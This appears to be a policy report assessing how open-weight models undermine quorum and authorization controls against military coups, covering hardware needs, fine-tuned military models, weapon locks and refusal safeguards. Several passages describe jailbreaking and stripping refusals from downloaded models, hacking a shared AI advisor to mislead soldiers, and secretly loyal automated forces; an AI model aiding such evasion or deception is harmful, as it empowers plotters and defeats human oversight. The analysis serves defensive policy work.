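Chinese developers also face a shortage of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result. The article suggests the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September 2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December does not yet show such an increase. In the worked example, a nine-month lag would keep the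 capability behind the gate for nine months, but it would not help with a task that open-weight models can already do.

American open releases have so far had little effect on the overall lag because the leading open models are Chinese. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and scored 323 on the Progress Index, which a closed model had reached about six months earlier. More releases like it would give US agencies a domestic choice without giving a faction anything stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

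The lag would shrink suddenly if a frontier company published its best weights. OpenAI held its best weights back in August 2025. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. If a frontier developer released open and closed models at the same level of capability, *L* in the formula would be zero, and a quorum rule on the closed model would withhold that capability from a plotter only until he set up his own copy of the open one.

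## The hardware and skills needed to run a copy

How quickly a plotter can set up a copy depends largely on the computer he can get. Anyone with a fast connection and a large hard disk can download a trillion-parameter model. But to run it, a computer must hold the weights in memory fast enough for its processors to read them many times a second, and most computers have far too little of that memory. Most military units could therefore download some models that they could not run.

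### Estimating the memory

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, nearly all of them weights. A computer stores each one as a string of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so the weights need

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

plus some working memory for the text the model is handling. Developers often save memory by rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, a step called quantization. The rounding loses detail but can cost little quality: NVIDIA reports that its model Nemotron 3 Ultra was as accurate at 4 bits as at 16 on nearly every benchmark. At 4 bits, the formula gives:

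- 21 billion parameters: 21 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10.5 GB
- 117 billion parameters: 117 × 4 ÷ 8 = 58.5 GB
- 1.05 trillion parameters: 1,050 × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 GB

Many data-centre accelerators have 80 GB of memory. The largest of these models takes up 525 GB, so it would need at least seven accelerators, not counting working memory.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have the first two sizes, and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 has the third. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026, and Mistral confirms this in its announcement.

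| Model | Formula at 4 bits | Published file | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.5 GB | 13.7 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.5 GB | 65.3 GB | One 80 GB accelerator |
| Mistral Large 4 | 525 GB | About 610 GB | A server with eight 80 GB accelerators, or four newer ones with more memory |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the file sizes and hardware for the two smaller models, and Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* confirms that OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b for laptops. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives Large 4's file size and the figure of four newer accelerators (Nvidia's B200 or B300). The figure of eight 80 GB accelerators is an estimate based only on the file size.

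All three files are bigger than the formula predicts because, even in a "4-bit" model, developers keep the layers that rounding would damage most at 8 or 16 bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 550 billion parameters should take 275 GB at 4 bits each, but NVIDIA's file is 352.3 GB. The files for these four models are 12 to 31 per cent larger than estimated, so the formula is best read as a minimum.

Working memory grows with the length of the text because the model stores intermediate results for every token to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new word. Based on OpenAI's published design, the memory needed by gpt-oss-120b is about 37 kilobytes per token if it stores those results at 16 bits. The longest text it accepts, 131,072 tokens, would take 4.8 GB. Weights and text together take about 70 GB, which still fits on one 80 GB accelerator. The smaller model would need about 17 GB for a text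 of that length, slightly more than the laptop has, so its user would be limited to shorter documents.

### Models that use only some of their weights

All three models in the table are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, along with one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model therefore uses about 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters, or 5 per cent, for any one token.

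This makes the model faster, because the processor does arithmetic only with the chosen weights. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compared gpt-oss-20b on a single accelerator with two conventional models of 32 and 34 billion parameters. It reports that gpt-oss-20b produced text faster and used less energy, although it took longer to produce the first token.

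The other 95 per cent of Large 4 still has to be in memory, because the router may choose different experts for the next token (Spider's Web, *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo*, 2026) and fetching them from a disk each time would be very slow. This design saves computing power but hardly any memory.

A user with plenty of memory may need only a modest processor. Spider's Web reports that Hugging Face's team ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, a 2,600-token answer takes about three minutes, which is slow but bearable for someone planning over several weeks. A plotter might therefore be able to run a trillion-parameter model on a desktop computer, without a server room that could raise suspicion.

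The 610 GB version can't fit into 512 GB, so the team must have used a more heavily compressed one. Versions at 1 or 2 bits take between 233 and 378 GB, but Lautier notes that nobody has published measurements of how much quality they lose. The desktop version may be much weaker, so Large 4's benchmark scores don't show that it satisfies premise 2 of the bypass argument.

### EdgeRunner 20B

A faction that can manage only a laptop has to use a small model. Further training might make up for the size, at least on military subjects, and EdgeRunner AI claims to have shown this with gpt-oss-20b. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, describe how the company fine-tuned the model on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. Language models did most of the work of preparing them:

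1. One model summarized each document.
2. Another used the summary and a passage from the document to write questions with answers.
3. A third checked each pair, then passed it, corrected it or threw it out.

EdgeRunner then compared the finished model with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions. It ran both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Another language model graded the answers.

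| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mostly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that their model matches or exceeds GPT-5 on military tasks in all but two cases. Fine-tuning did little harm to its general performance. In 18 comparisons with the original gpt-oss-20b on general benchmarks, the new model did significantly worse in only one, a test of school mathematics at low reasoning effort.

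The seven ties are weaker evidence than the word "parity" suggests. A tie means the test found no statistically significant difference, which can happen because the models are equally good or because the test is too small to tell. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but with only 142 questions the uncertainty was so large that this counted as a tie. A 32 per cent higher error rate in combat medicine also counted as a tie. FitzGerald and colleagues give only relative error rates, so a reader can't tell whether the two models got 5 per cent of the answers wrong or 50.

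EdgeRunner built both the model and the tests, so its results are much weaker evidence than those of an independent test would be. A former US Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. For the other three sets, the company reused the automated process that had produced its training data, with different instructions, and three army officers checked the output. The company removed test questions that closely matched the training data, but the two probably still resembled each other in style and subject, which would favour its model. It keeps the questions secret for national security reasons and offers an audit to US service members and civil servants.

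Newer closed models have long since overtaken GPT-5, so a model that matches it is no longer at the frontier. But small models have improved too, and a company that repeated the project today could start from a better one.

The kind of question tested matters more for an authorization gate than the score does. The tests measured whether a model could answer correctly from official doctrine, which an officer plotting a coup would already know or could look up. FitzGerald and colleagues list synthesizing military plans among the jobs a small model can do as well as a cloud service, but none of the four test sets required a model to plan an operation from start to finish. The EdgeRunner 20B results are therefore fairly good evidence that a laptop can run a competent military reference assistant, but little evidence about whether it can do the work for which a quorum rule would require approval.

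A model this size runs fast enough on consumer hardware. FitzGerald and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a MacBook Pro. A desktop with a high-end gaming card reached 262, faster than the 155 they quote for GPT-5 over the internet.

### What a copy costs and who has to run it

The developer of an open-weight model has already paid for training, which is the most expensive part. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million accelerator-hours, according to OpenAI, or about 240 years on a single accelerator. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free and needs only one accelerator to run it.

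Using a large model through a hosted service is also cheap enough that the cost would stop few conspiracies. Lautier gives Mistral's price for Large 4 as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that a heavy user who gives an AI agent 25 tasks every working day would pay $6,273 a year at GPT-5's prices. The same volume would cost about $3,000 at Mistral's prices.

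But the plotter has to find his own hardware to avoid leaving records with the service, and most of the expense of a private copy comes from this need for secrecy. A server with eight accelerators costs far more than a laptop and is harder to explain, because it appears on an invoice and needs a room with enough power and cooling. CSET observes that many systems outside data centres have less computing and electrical power, so authorized field units face this problem too.

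A senior officer may not have to buy any hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which would have 1,280 GB of memory in total. That is enough for even the 8-bit version of Large 4, which takes a little over 1,000 GB. The head of such a laboratory already has the machine and would only have to hide how it was being used.

Staffing needs rise with the size of the model and how much a group wants to change it. One person can use a small model on a laptop with software such as EdgeRunner's. A server that runs a trillion-parameter model probably needs at least one experienced administrator. Fine-tuning takes more people. The EdgeRunner paper has 20 authors, in addition to the officers who checked the tests, and the team carried out more than 40 full training runs on a cluster of machines.

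A faction could manage with fewer people, because many of those runs were experiments to find settings that worked, and it wouldn't need to publish test results. But every specialist it recruited could expose the plot. Its safest choice is usually an unmodified model on hardware that a member already controls.

### One copy and an AI workforce

A leader who wanted to replace a ministry's staff with AI workers loyal only to him would need thousands of instances of a model, each working on its own task. A single machine can run several at once, because they share one set of weights in memory and each adds only its own working memory. The number of accelerators he needs therefore grows much more slowly than the number of instances.

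The most favourable figure comes from NVIDIA, which ran Mistral Large 3, an earlier model with 675 billion parameters, on a system designed for such work. The system produced over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt at 40 tokens a second per user, enough for 125,000 simultaneous users. If each accelerator, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, a megawatt powers 500 accelerators and each serves 250 instances. A workforce of 10,000 instances would then need 40 accelerators. Large 4 uses about 27 per cent more parameters for each token than Large 3, which raises the number to about 50.

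This is a seller's best result, and agents processing long documents would probably do much worse. The table adds two less favourable cases for the same 10,000 instances.

| Assumptions | Accelerators for one copy | Accelerators for 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4 at NVIDIA's rate | 4 | About 50 |
| Large 4 at a tenth of that rate | 4 | About 500 |
| gpt-oss-120b on 80 GB accelerators, each instance handling a text of the maximum length | 1 | About 3,300 |

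The last row follows from the memory figures above. An 80 GB accelerator that holds gpt-oss-120b has just under 15 GB left, which is enough for three texts at 4.8 GB each, so 10,000 instances need about 3,300 accelerators. On these assumptions, a workforce needs between 12 and 3,300 times as many accelerators as a single copy, depending heavily on how much text each instance keeps in memory.

A faction with one copy of the model could also run many instances of it at once. At a tenth of NVIDIA's rate, the four accelerators that Large 4 needs could support about 80. The number might be lower, since NVIDIA's system gains much of its speed by closely linking 72 accelerators. Even a few dozen instances could draft separate orders for every battalion in a division overnight, which would otherwise take a staff of officers who might reveal the plan.

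To replace an army's personnel or run a government, a faction would need hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and perhaps several megawatts of power, for as long as it wanted to stay in control. A colonel could hardly assemble that hardware in secret. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company might not have to, because people who report to them already run data centres of that size.

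## What a copy can do without weapons, accounts or secret data

A faction that runs a model on its own machine can get advice and drafts at any hour, but it gains no soldiers, passwords or secret files. On the downstream view, the copy is therefore unimportant. This claim is easier to test one task at a time, because an authorization gate can cover many kinds of work and a copy can do only some of them.

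### Four classes of task

The table sorts tasks by what they need besides a capable model.

| What the task needs | What a quorum rule on the closed system stops | What a copy restores | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (drafting, analysis, general planning) | The service gives no answer until enough approvers sign | Nearly all of the work, at the quality of the best model the faction can run | Any refusal that the developer trained into the model |
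| Internal data (personnel files, supply records, intelligence) | The service doesn't search or summarize the records | The ability to sort and summarize records that somebody supplies | Whoever controls the records |
| An account on a military network | The service sends nothing | Drafts that a person must send | Login checks, and the people who receive the orders |
| Control of weapons or vehicles | The service passes on no release command | Advice about using them | Locks, guards and crews |

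Secret data is harder to keep from a copy than weapons or accounts are. An officer who has worked with a set of files for years can type what he remembers into his own computer. Stolen records, like published weights, cannot be taken back, and a copy makes them more useful. Someone who stole 50,000 personnel files used to need many clerks to go through them. If each file is 500 tokens long and the copy reads 1,000 tokens a second, it can read them all in about seven hours.

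An officer can use his own account to send an order that a copy drafted, so account controls have to apply to every order, including those that a person appears to have written.

### Ten tasks behind one gate

Suppose the imaginary army applies its three-of-five rule to ten tasks. The tasks and the counts based on them are invented.

| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a speech announcing a state of emergency | Model only |
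| 2. Summarize the law on emergency powers | Model only |
| 3. Draft a general timetable for moving troops by road | Model only |
| 4. Write letters to undecided officers | Model only |
| 5. Sort officers by likely loyalty, using their personnel files | Internal data |
| 6. Find the units that are short of fuel, using supply records | Internal data |
| 7. Summarize the week's secret intelligence reports | Internal data |
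| 8. Send movement orders over the command network | An account |
| 9. Change the guard roster at the defence ministry | An account |
| 10. Release armed drones | Weapon release |

Anyone with a capable copy of the model can do the first four tasks immediately, without authorization. The other six stay blocked only if the army controls access to its data, accounts and weapons separately from the authorization check in its AI service.

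| What has its own controls | Tasks open to a plotter with a copy |
|---|---|
| Data, accounts and weapons | 4 of 10 |
| Accounts and weapons | 7 of 10 |
| Data | 7 of 10 |
| Nothing | 10 of 10 |

The ten tasks are not equally important, though these counts weight them equally. A general who wants to seize the capital needs at least one of the last three, so a firm lock on those could stop him even though a copy can do four tasks for him. A president who is slowly dismantling the courts might get most of what he wants from the first four, so the downstream view is much stronger against the general.

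### Controls on data, accounts and hardware

Most officers need to open only one personnel file at a time. An army could allow that without approval and require three approvals before anyone exports a thousand. A patient thief could still take files one by one, but the rule would limit how much he could feed to a copy of the model before someone noticed, provided that people outside his unit read the access log.

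Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies use separation of duties, which means dividing a job among teams so that nobody controls every stage. An army could do the same with its accounts, so that the officer who drafts an order cannot also release it.

Under the original three-of-five rule, the approvers sign a request to the model. A stronger version has them sign the finished order instead, so each battalion's own equipment can check the signatures before anyone acts. The same check applies whether the army's service, a downloaded model or an officer wrote the text. The drawback is that every movement order on home soil then needs three signatures, even when no AI was involved.

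Hardware controls would catch only large projects. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI research projects that use a lot of computing power could require sign-off from more people. Such a rule in a military data centre might expose an attempt to run 10,000 instances of a model. It would miss a single copy on a home desktop computer, which is enough for the first four tasks.

### Permissive action links

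The strictest downstream controls are on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on the weapon itself. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs supplements to the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. Once a PAL is in place, whether a crew can enable the weapon depends on having the code, according to a US government paper on the website President and the Bomb. In outline, it works like this:

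1. The crew has the weapon but not the code.
2. Someone higher in the chain of command sends the code when the president orders the weapon's use.
3. The crew enters it. If it matches, the lock lets the crew go on to arm the weapon.
4. On later models, too many wrong codes disable the weapon.

A PAL checks only the code, so a crew without the code would still have a locked weapon, even if the best AI model had done the planning. Some of the PALs described in the 1970s paper used four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. If such a lock permitted five attempts (an invented figure), a guesser would have one chance in 2,000. A more capable model wouldn't improve those odds, because a randomly chosen code has no pattern to work out.

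The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes how US nuclear weapons also contain stronglinks, devices that guard against accidents such as fires and lightning, not against theft. A stronglink keeps electrical energy away from the parts that would set off the weapon until it receives a particular signal. One of these signals indicates human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon cannot store it. A designer of digital locks for AI could borrow this idea, since an intruder who takes over a machine can't steal a secret that isn't in it.

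Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The military checks their backgrounds and health before certifying them and keeps evaluating them afterwards. Some officials can see secret information about how someone might deliberately detonate a weapon without authority. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) bars them from two-person teams that could get access to one. Some people will know the weak points, so the directive keeps them away from the weapons. That is a sensible precedent for a world in which copies of a model make general expertise easy to get.

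Even these controls have limits, which open-weight models don't change. The Department of Defense directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without implying absolute assurance. It also makes the president the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, so although a PAL can stop a rogue colonel, the US system has no quorum that could stop a president.

### Conventional weapons and drones

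Soldiers can take over a radio station with ordinary rifles and trucks, which, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need an authorization code. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which only ten soldiers carried out.

Armies do have approval rules for conventional strikes, but these depend on rank, not on a lock. Lawfare's *Biden administration faces reckoning* describes how US planners estimate the civilian harm a strike might cause. As the estimate rises, the strike requires more precautions and eventually the approval of a higher-ranking commander. The rules change with the theatre and the administration:

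- For drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, commanders needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president, according to a leaked study that CBS News describes.
- In Iraq and Syria, nearly all strikes that put civilians at risk once needed formal approval from the four-star head of US Central Command. Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) reports that the Pentagon then began to give this authority to commanders on the ground.
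- In 2025 the Trump administration let high-ranking officers strike officially designated terrorists without White House approval (Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025)).

The arrangement for Yemen and Somalia was in effect a seven-of-seven quorum rule. If each approver is out of reach one time in ten, it blocks a lawful strike 52 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). Delay was one of the reasons for the 2025 change. Air Force Times reports that military leaders thought the previous White House had been too involved in approving strikes, which made them slow to hit targets that might soon move. A defence official later told The War Zone (*Rapid strike on smuggling ship off Africa highlights increased authorities*) that US forces had carried out 20 strikes in Somalia so far that year, compared with ten in all of the previous year. Looser rules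 may explain only part of the increase, since militants there had also become more active.

An officer has no legal authority to attack his own capital, but he has working weapons and a trained crew, and he doesn't have to wait for a code. A quorum rule on an AI service can't stop an order he gives by radio. History also suggests that a slow quorum rule for conventional force may not last long, because the commanders it delays will press for its removal.

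Putting a PAL on every drone would be difficult for the same reason. An enemy who jammed the signal carrying the code would disarm the whole unit. Davidson and colleagues suggest a firm rule against fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, an idea they call speculative, which might avoid some of this. A designer could enforce the rule with a lock that let the drone fire on its commander's order abroad but also required a code from several people at home. The lock would depend on accurate location data, however, and satellite navigation can be jammed or faked.

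Such a lock would also have to cover more than weapons. Davidson and colleagues argue that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended use, so a fleet of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly convert for fighting needs similar safeguards.

### Plotters who already have access

The people most likely to attempt a coup tend to have files, accounts and troops already. In the ten-task example, a general might be lawfully able to read personnel files and supply records and have an account that can send movement orders. He would add tasks 5, 6 and 8 to the four his copy can do, for a total of seven. The army's controls on data and accounts would not stop him even if they all worked, because he is authorized to use both.

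He had those three kinds of access before he downloaded anything, so they didn't come from the copy. The weakness is that one person can use them alone. If exporting files and sending orders each required agreement from someone outside his command, and that person refused, he would be back to four. This is a good reason to use quorum rules downstream, where many armies may still rely on a single login.

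Plotters can do some of their work without a computer. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a common tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that a coup is under way and that everyone present has agreed to it. When nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. A copy might help with the speech, but the plotters need senior rank to get the commanders to attend. Requiring signatures on orders would make it harder to use the commanders' silence to move troops, though soldiers can still obey a spoken command.

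A head of state is the hardest person to restrain with downstream controls, because he may be able to appoint the approvers, change the rules about who sees which files, or dismiss the people who run the network. These controls restrain him only to the extent that a court, a legislature or the officers themselves share the power to grant access.

### Cyber ability as a route to access

The second serious objection is that a model good at hacking could get a plotter the accounts and data he lacks. The four classes would then start to merge, because a faction that had only a model could use it to obtain the rest.

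The cyber scores of recent open-weight models are some evidence that a copy could be dangerous without weapons, accounts or secret data, but they don't measure what it could do against a monitored military command network. The evidence is strong enough that the danger shouldn't be treated as zero, but not strong enough to quantify it.

An invented number can still show what a designer should worry about. Suppose a copy has a one-in-ten chance of defeating the control on each of the six blocked tasks. On average, it opens

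4 + 6 × 0.1 = 4.6 tasks.

If the six controls fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If all six run on the same software, so that a single flaw would disable all six, the chance of losing all ten tasks rises to one in ten. The army is then in far greater danger, even though the average is still 4.6 tasks.

Davidson and colleagues think this shared weakness is plausible in future armies. If AI systems from one project design most military systems in a hurry, they may reuse the same techniques and software, and a few flaws could compromise most of the systems they design. Nuclear engineers dealt with a similar problem by making safety devices independent. According to the Department of Defense handbook, a weapon typically has two different stronglinks with different patterns, so that if a flaw causes one to fail, the other still protects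 the weapon. An army could likewise buy its network gate and its weapon locks from different suppliers, and keep at least one of them off the network.

Hackers might also try to change what people believe. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers stand aside, although no weapon lock has failed. An army could protect itself by having its officers take advice from more than one system. The hackers in the scenario have access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, and a downloaded model would probably be much weaker.

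### When AI replaces people who might refuse

Every task in the example that needs an account or a weapon also involves people, who can refuse or report what they see. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as an example of officials refusing. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals made it impossible to remove the prosecutor quietly.

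A copy weakens this check even when it does nothing except planning. A coup plan used to require staff officers to write timetables, read files and draft orders, and any one of them might have talked. Suppose that each person who knows of the plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that nobody reports it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a copy replaces 17 of them, leaving three, the chance rises to 0.95³, or about 0.86. The figures are invented, but the effect is real, and it is the best argument against the claim that tasks needing only the model are harmless. Even if the copy plans no better than the staff officers it replaces, it helps the plotter because he no longer has to trust them.

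Armies may also remove people from their own systems for reasons unrelated to a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, military leaders will inevitably decide to replace human operators with faster and potentially cheaper AI. It suggests that each country might even want its adversaries to keep human control of their forces, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than hostile soldiers. It also asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for the kind of disobedience people are capable of.

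Davidson and colleagues write that today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and that human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. If an army removes the operators and changes nothing else, nobody has that responsibility. Davidson and colleagues would like future systems to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists that the orders are legal. But they also warn that a leader with AI help could write justifications designed to persuade such a system, perhaps by exploiting a loophole that human soldiers wouldn't take seriously.

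An army that builds its weapons on an open-weight model makes the weapons' refusals easier to study, because anyone they are supposed to refuse can download a similar model and see how it behaves. The army therefore shouldn't rely on the model's judgement as its only safeguard.

A machine that does nothing when the law is unclear isn't much of a safeguard either. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of an automated force to be secretly loyal to him, if the other 90 per cent were built to stay inactive in a constitutional crisis. The machines loyal to him would take the buildings unopposed. So an automated force needs to refuse unlawful orders, but people with lawful authority also need a way to use it, or at least to switch off the disloyal machines.

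Quorum rules on release become more valuable as armies automate. Soldiers act as informal approvers because each of them can refuse to carry out an order. If one command moves a hundred machines instead of a hundred soldiers, the formal approvers may be the only people who can refuse.

### Which quorum rules lose most

Authorization rules that cover advice and planning lose the most effectiveness, because a copy of an open-weight model can do nearly all of that work. Such a rule still delays a plotter's access to the newest abilities, but it also slows the army's work every time an honest officer has to wait for three signatures on a planning memo.

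Copies of a model weaken rules about data and orders much less if the army applies those rules to the records and orders themselves, rather than to the AI. Suppose three people must approve any AI search of the personnel files, but one person can export the files. That person can easily avoid the rule by searching the exported files with a copy of the model. Requiring three people to approve the export would keep the files from the copy until they agree.

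Open-weight models weaken quorum rules on physical release the least, because help with planning doesn't supply a missing code or a second key. That is reassuring for nuclear weapons, at least below the level of the president. It is less reassuring for conventional weapons, because few quorum rules cover rifles, trucks or most drones.

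## Refusals and release rules as restraints on copies

Downstream controls barely limit the advice and planning a copy can provide. A developer can limit both by training a model to refuse some requests before publishing the weights, and a government can try to influence which weights developers publish. Neither can do much about a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

### What the holder of a copy can leave out

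In June 2026, US officials acted on a possible jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) in Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards. Users could not keep the old version. The day after the US order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. If someone finds a jailbreak in that model, Z.ai can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

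The provider of a closed model can also watch for jailbreak attempts and close accounts. Suppose each attempt has an 8 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If the provider closes an account after three attempts, the user has a 22 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.92³). A user running an open-weight model on his own machine could make 20 attempts without anyone seeing the failures, which would raise his chance to 81 per cent (1 − 0.92²⁰).

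Some open-weight models' refusals take much less persistence to overcome. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites 2025 tests by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. A plotter with a copy of a model like DeepSeek's might not need to retrain it.

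### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Because a small number of harmful examples can undo ordinary refusal training, researchers have looked for safeguards that last through further training.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The paper reports that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards often failed after a few steps.

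Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this method and a related one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could be enough to make a safeguard fail. They warn that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt,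 for instance through a search tool.

The attack in that test was fairly small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the attack needed about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An accelerator that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the computation in about nine hours, so the result is better evidence about a lone attacker than about a laboratory with months to work.

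Filtering training data would also do less against a coup than against a biological weapon. A developer can leave out specialist papers on viruses and still have a good general model. Drafting movement orders, however, takes geography, arithmetic and clear writing. No developer could remove these without ruining the product, and the officer can type in the local facts. Refusals have a similar weakness, because an order to move two battalions reads the same whether or not the officer has the authority to give it, so a model that sees only the text has little basis for refusing.

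Developers of military AI have also published work on reducing refusals in open-weight models.

It is therefore safer for a developer to assume before release that somebody will remove the refusals. OpenAI reports that it did this with gpt-oss, fine-tuning the larger model as a capable attacker might, and that the result still fell short of its threshold for high biological, chemical or cyber capability. A test like this measures how capable an attacker could make the model, but it can prevent misuse only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails.

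### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

Closed systems can lose their refusals too, because a large customer can negotiate over them. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US Defense Department asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a contract document that The Intercept, a US news site, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document expands a 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop military prototypes.

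OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract leaves it out. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a separate paper signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports the Pentagon's statement that no active contract contains the phrase. The documents are good evidence that the department wanted fewer refusals, but they don't settle whether it got them.

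The request may be innocent, since soldiers have lawful reasons to ask about weapons and targets. But a general plotting a coup would use the same compliant model, and the less a model refuses, the more an army depends on approvers who can refuse. The closed system still has one advantage over a copy that someone can retrain without asking anybody, because the department had to ask its supplier in writing, and a journalist eventually read the request.

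### The White House testing framework

Once a model's weights are published, no one can keep them from a faction, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The main US testing programme reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary programme in which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Three people familiar with the policy said it would examine the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced US models and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

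*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models made by US companies are exempt from the review. According to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times, officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt. The newspaper calls this a setback for Amodei, who had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

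The public evidence for the exemption is still what unnamed people told reporters in August. On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions*.

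The government has had more influence over closed models than the word "voluntary" suggests. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how, in June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch followed in July, after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. If the reports of an exemption are right, the government has less influence over models that nobody can recall than over models that a provider could still correct or switch off.

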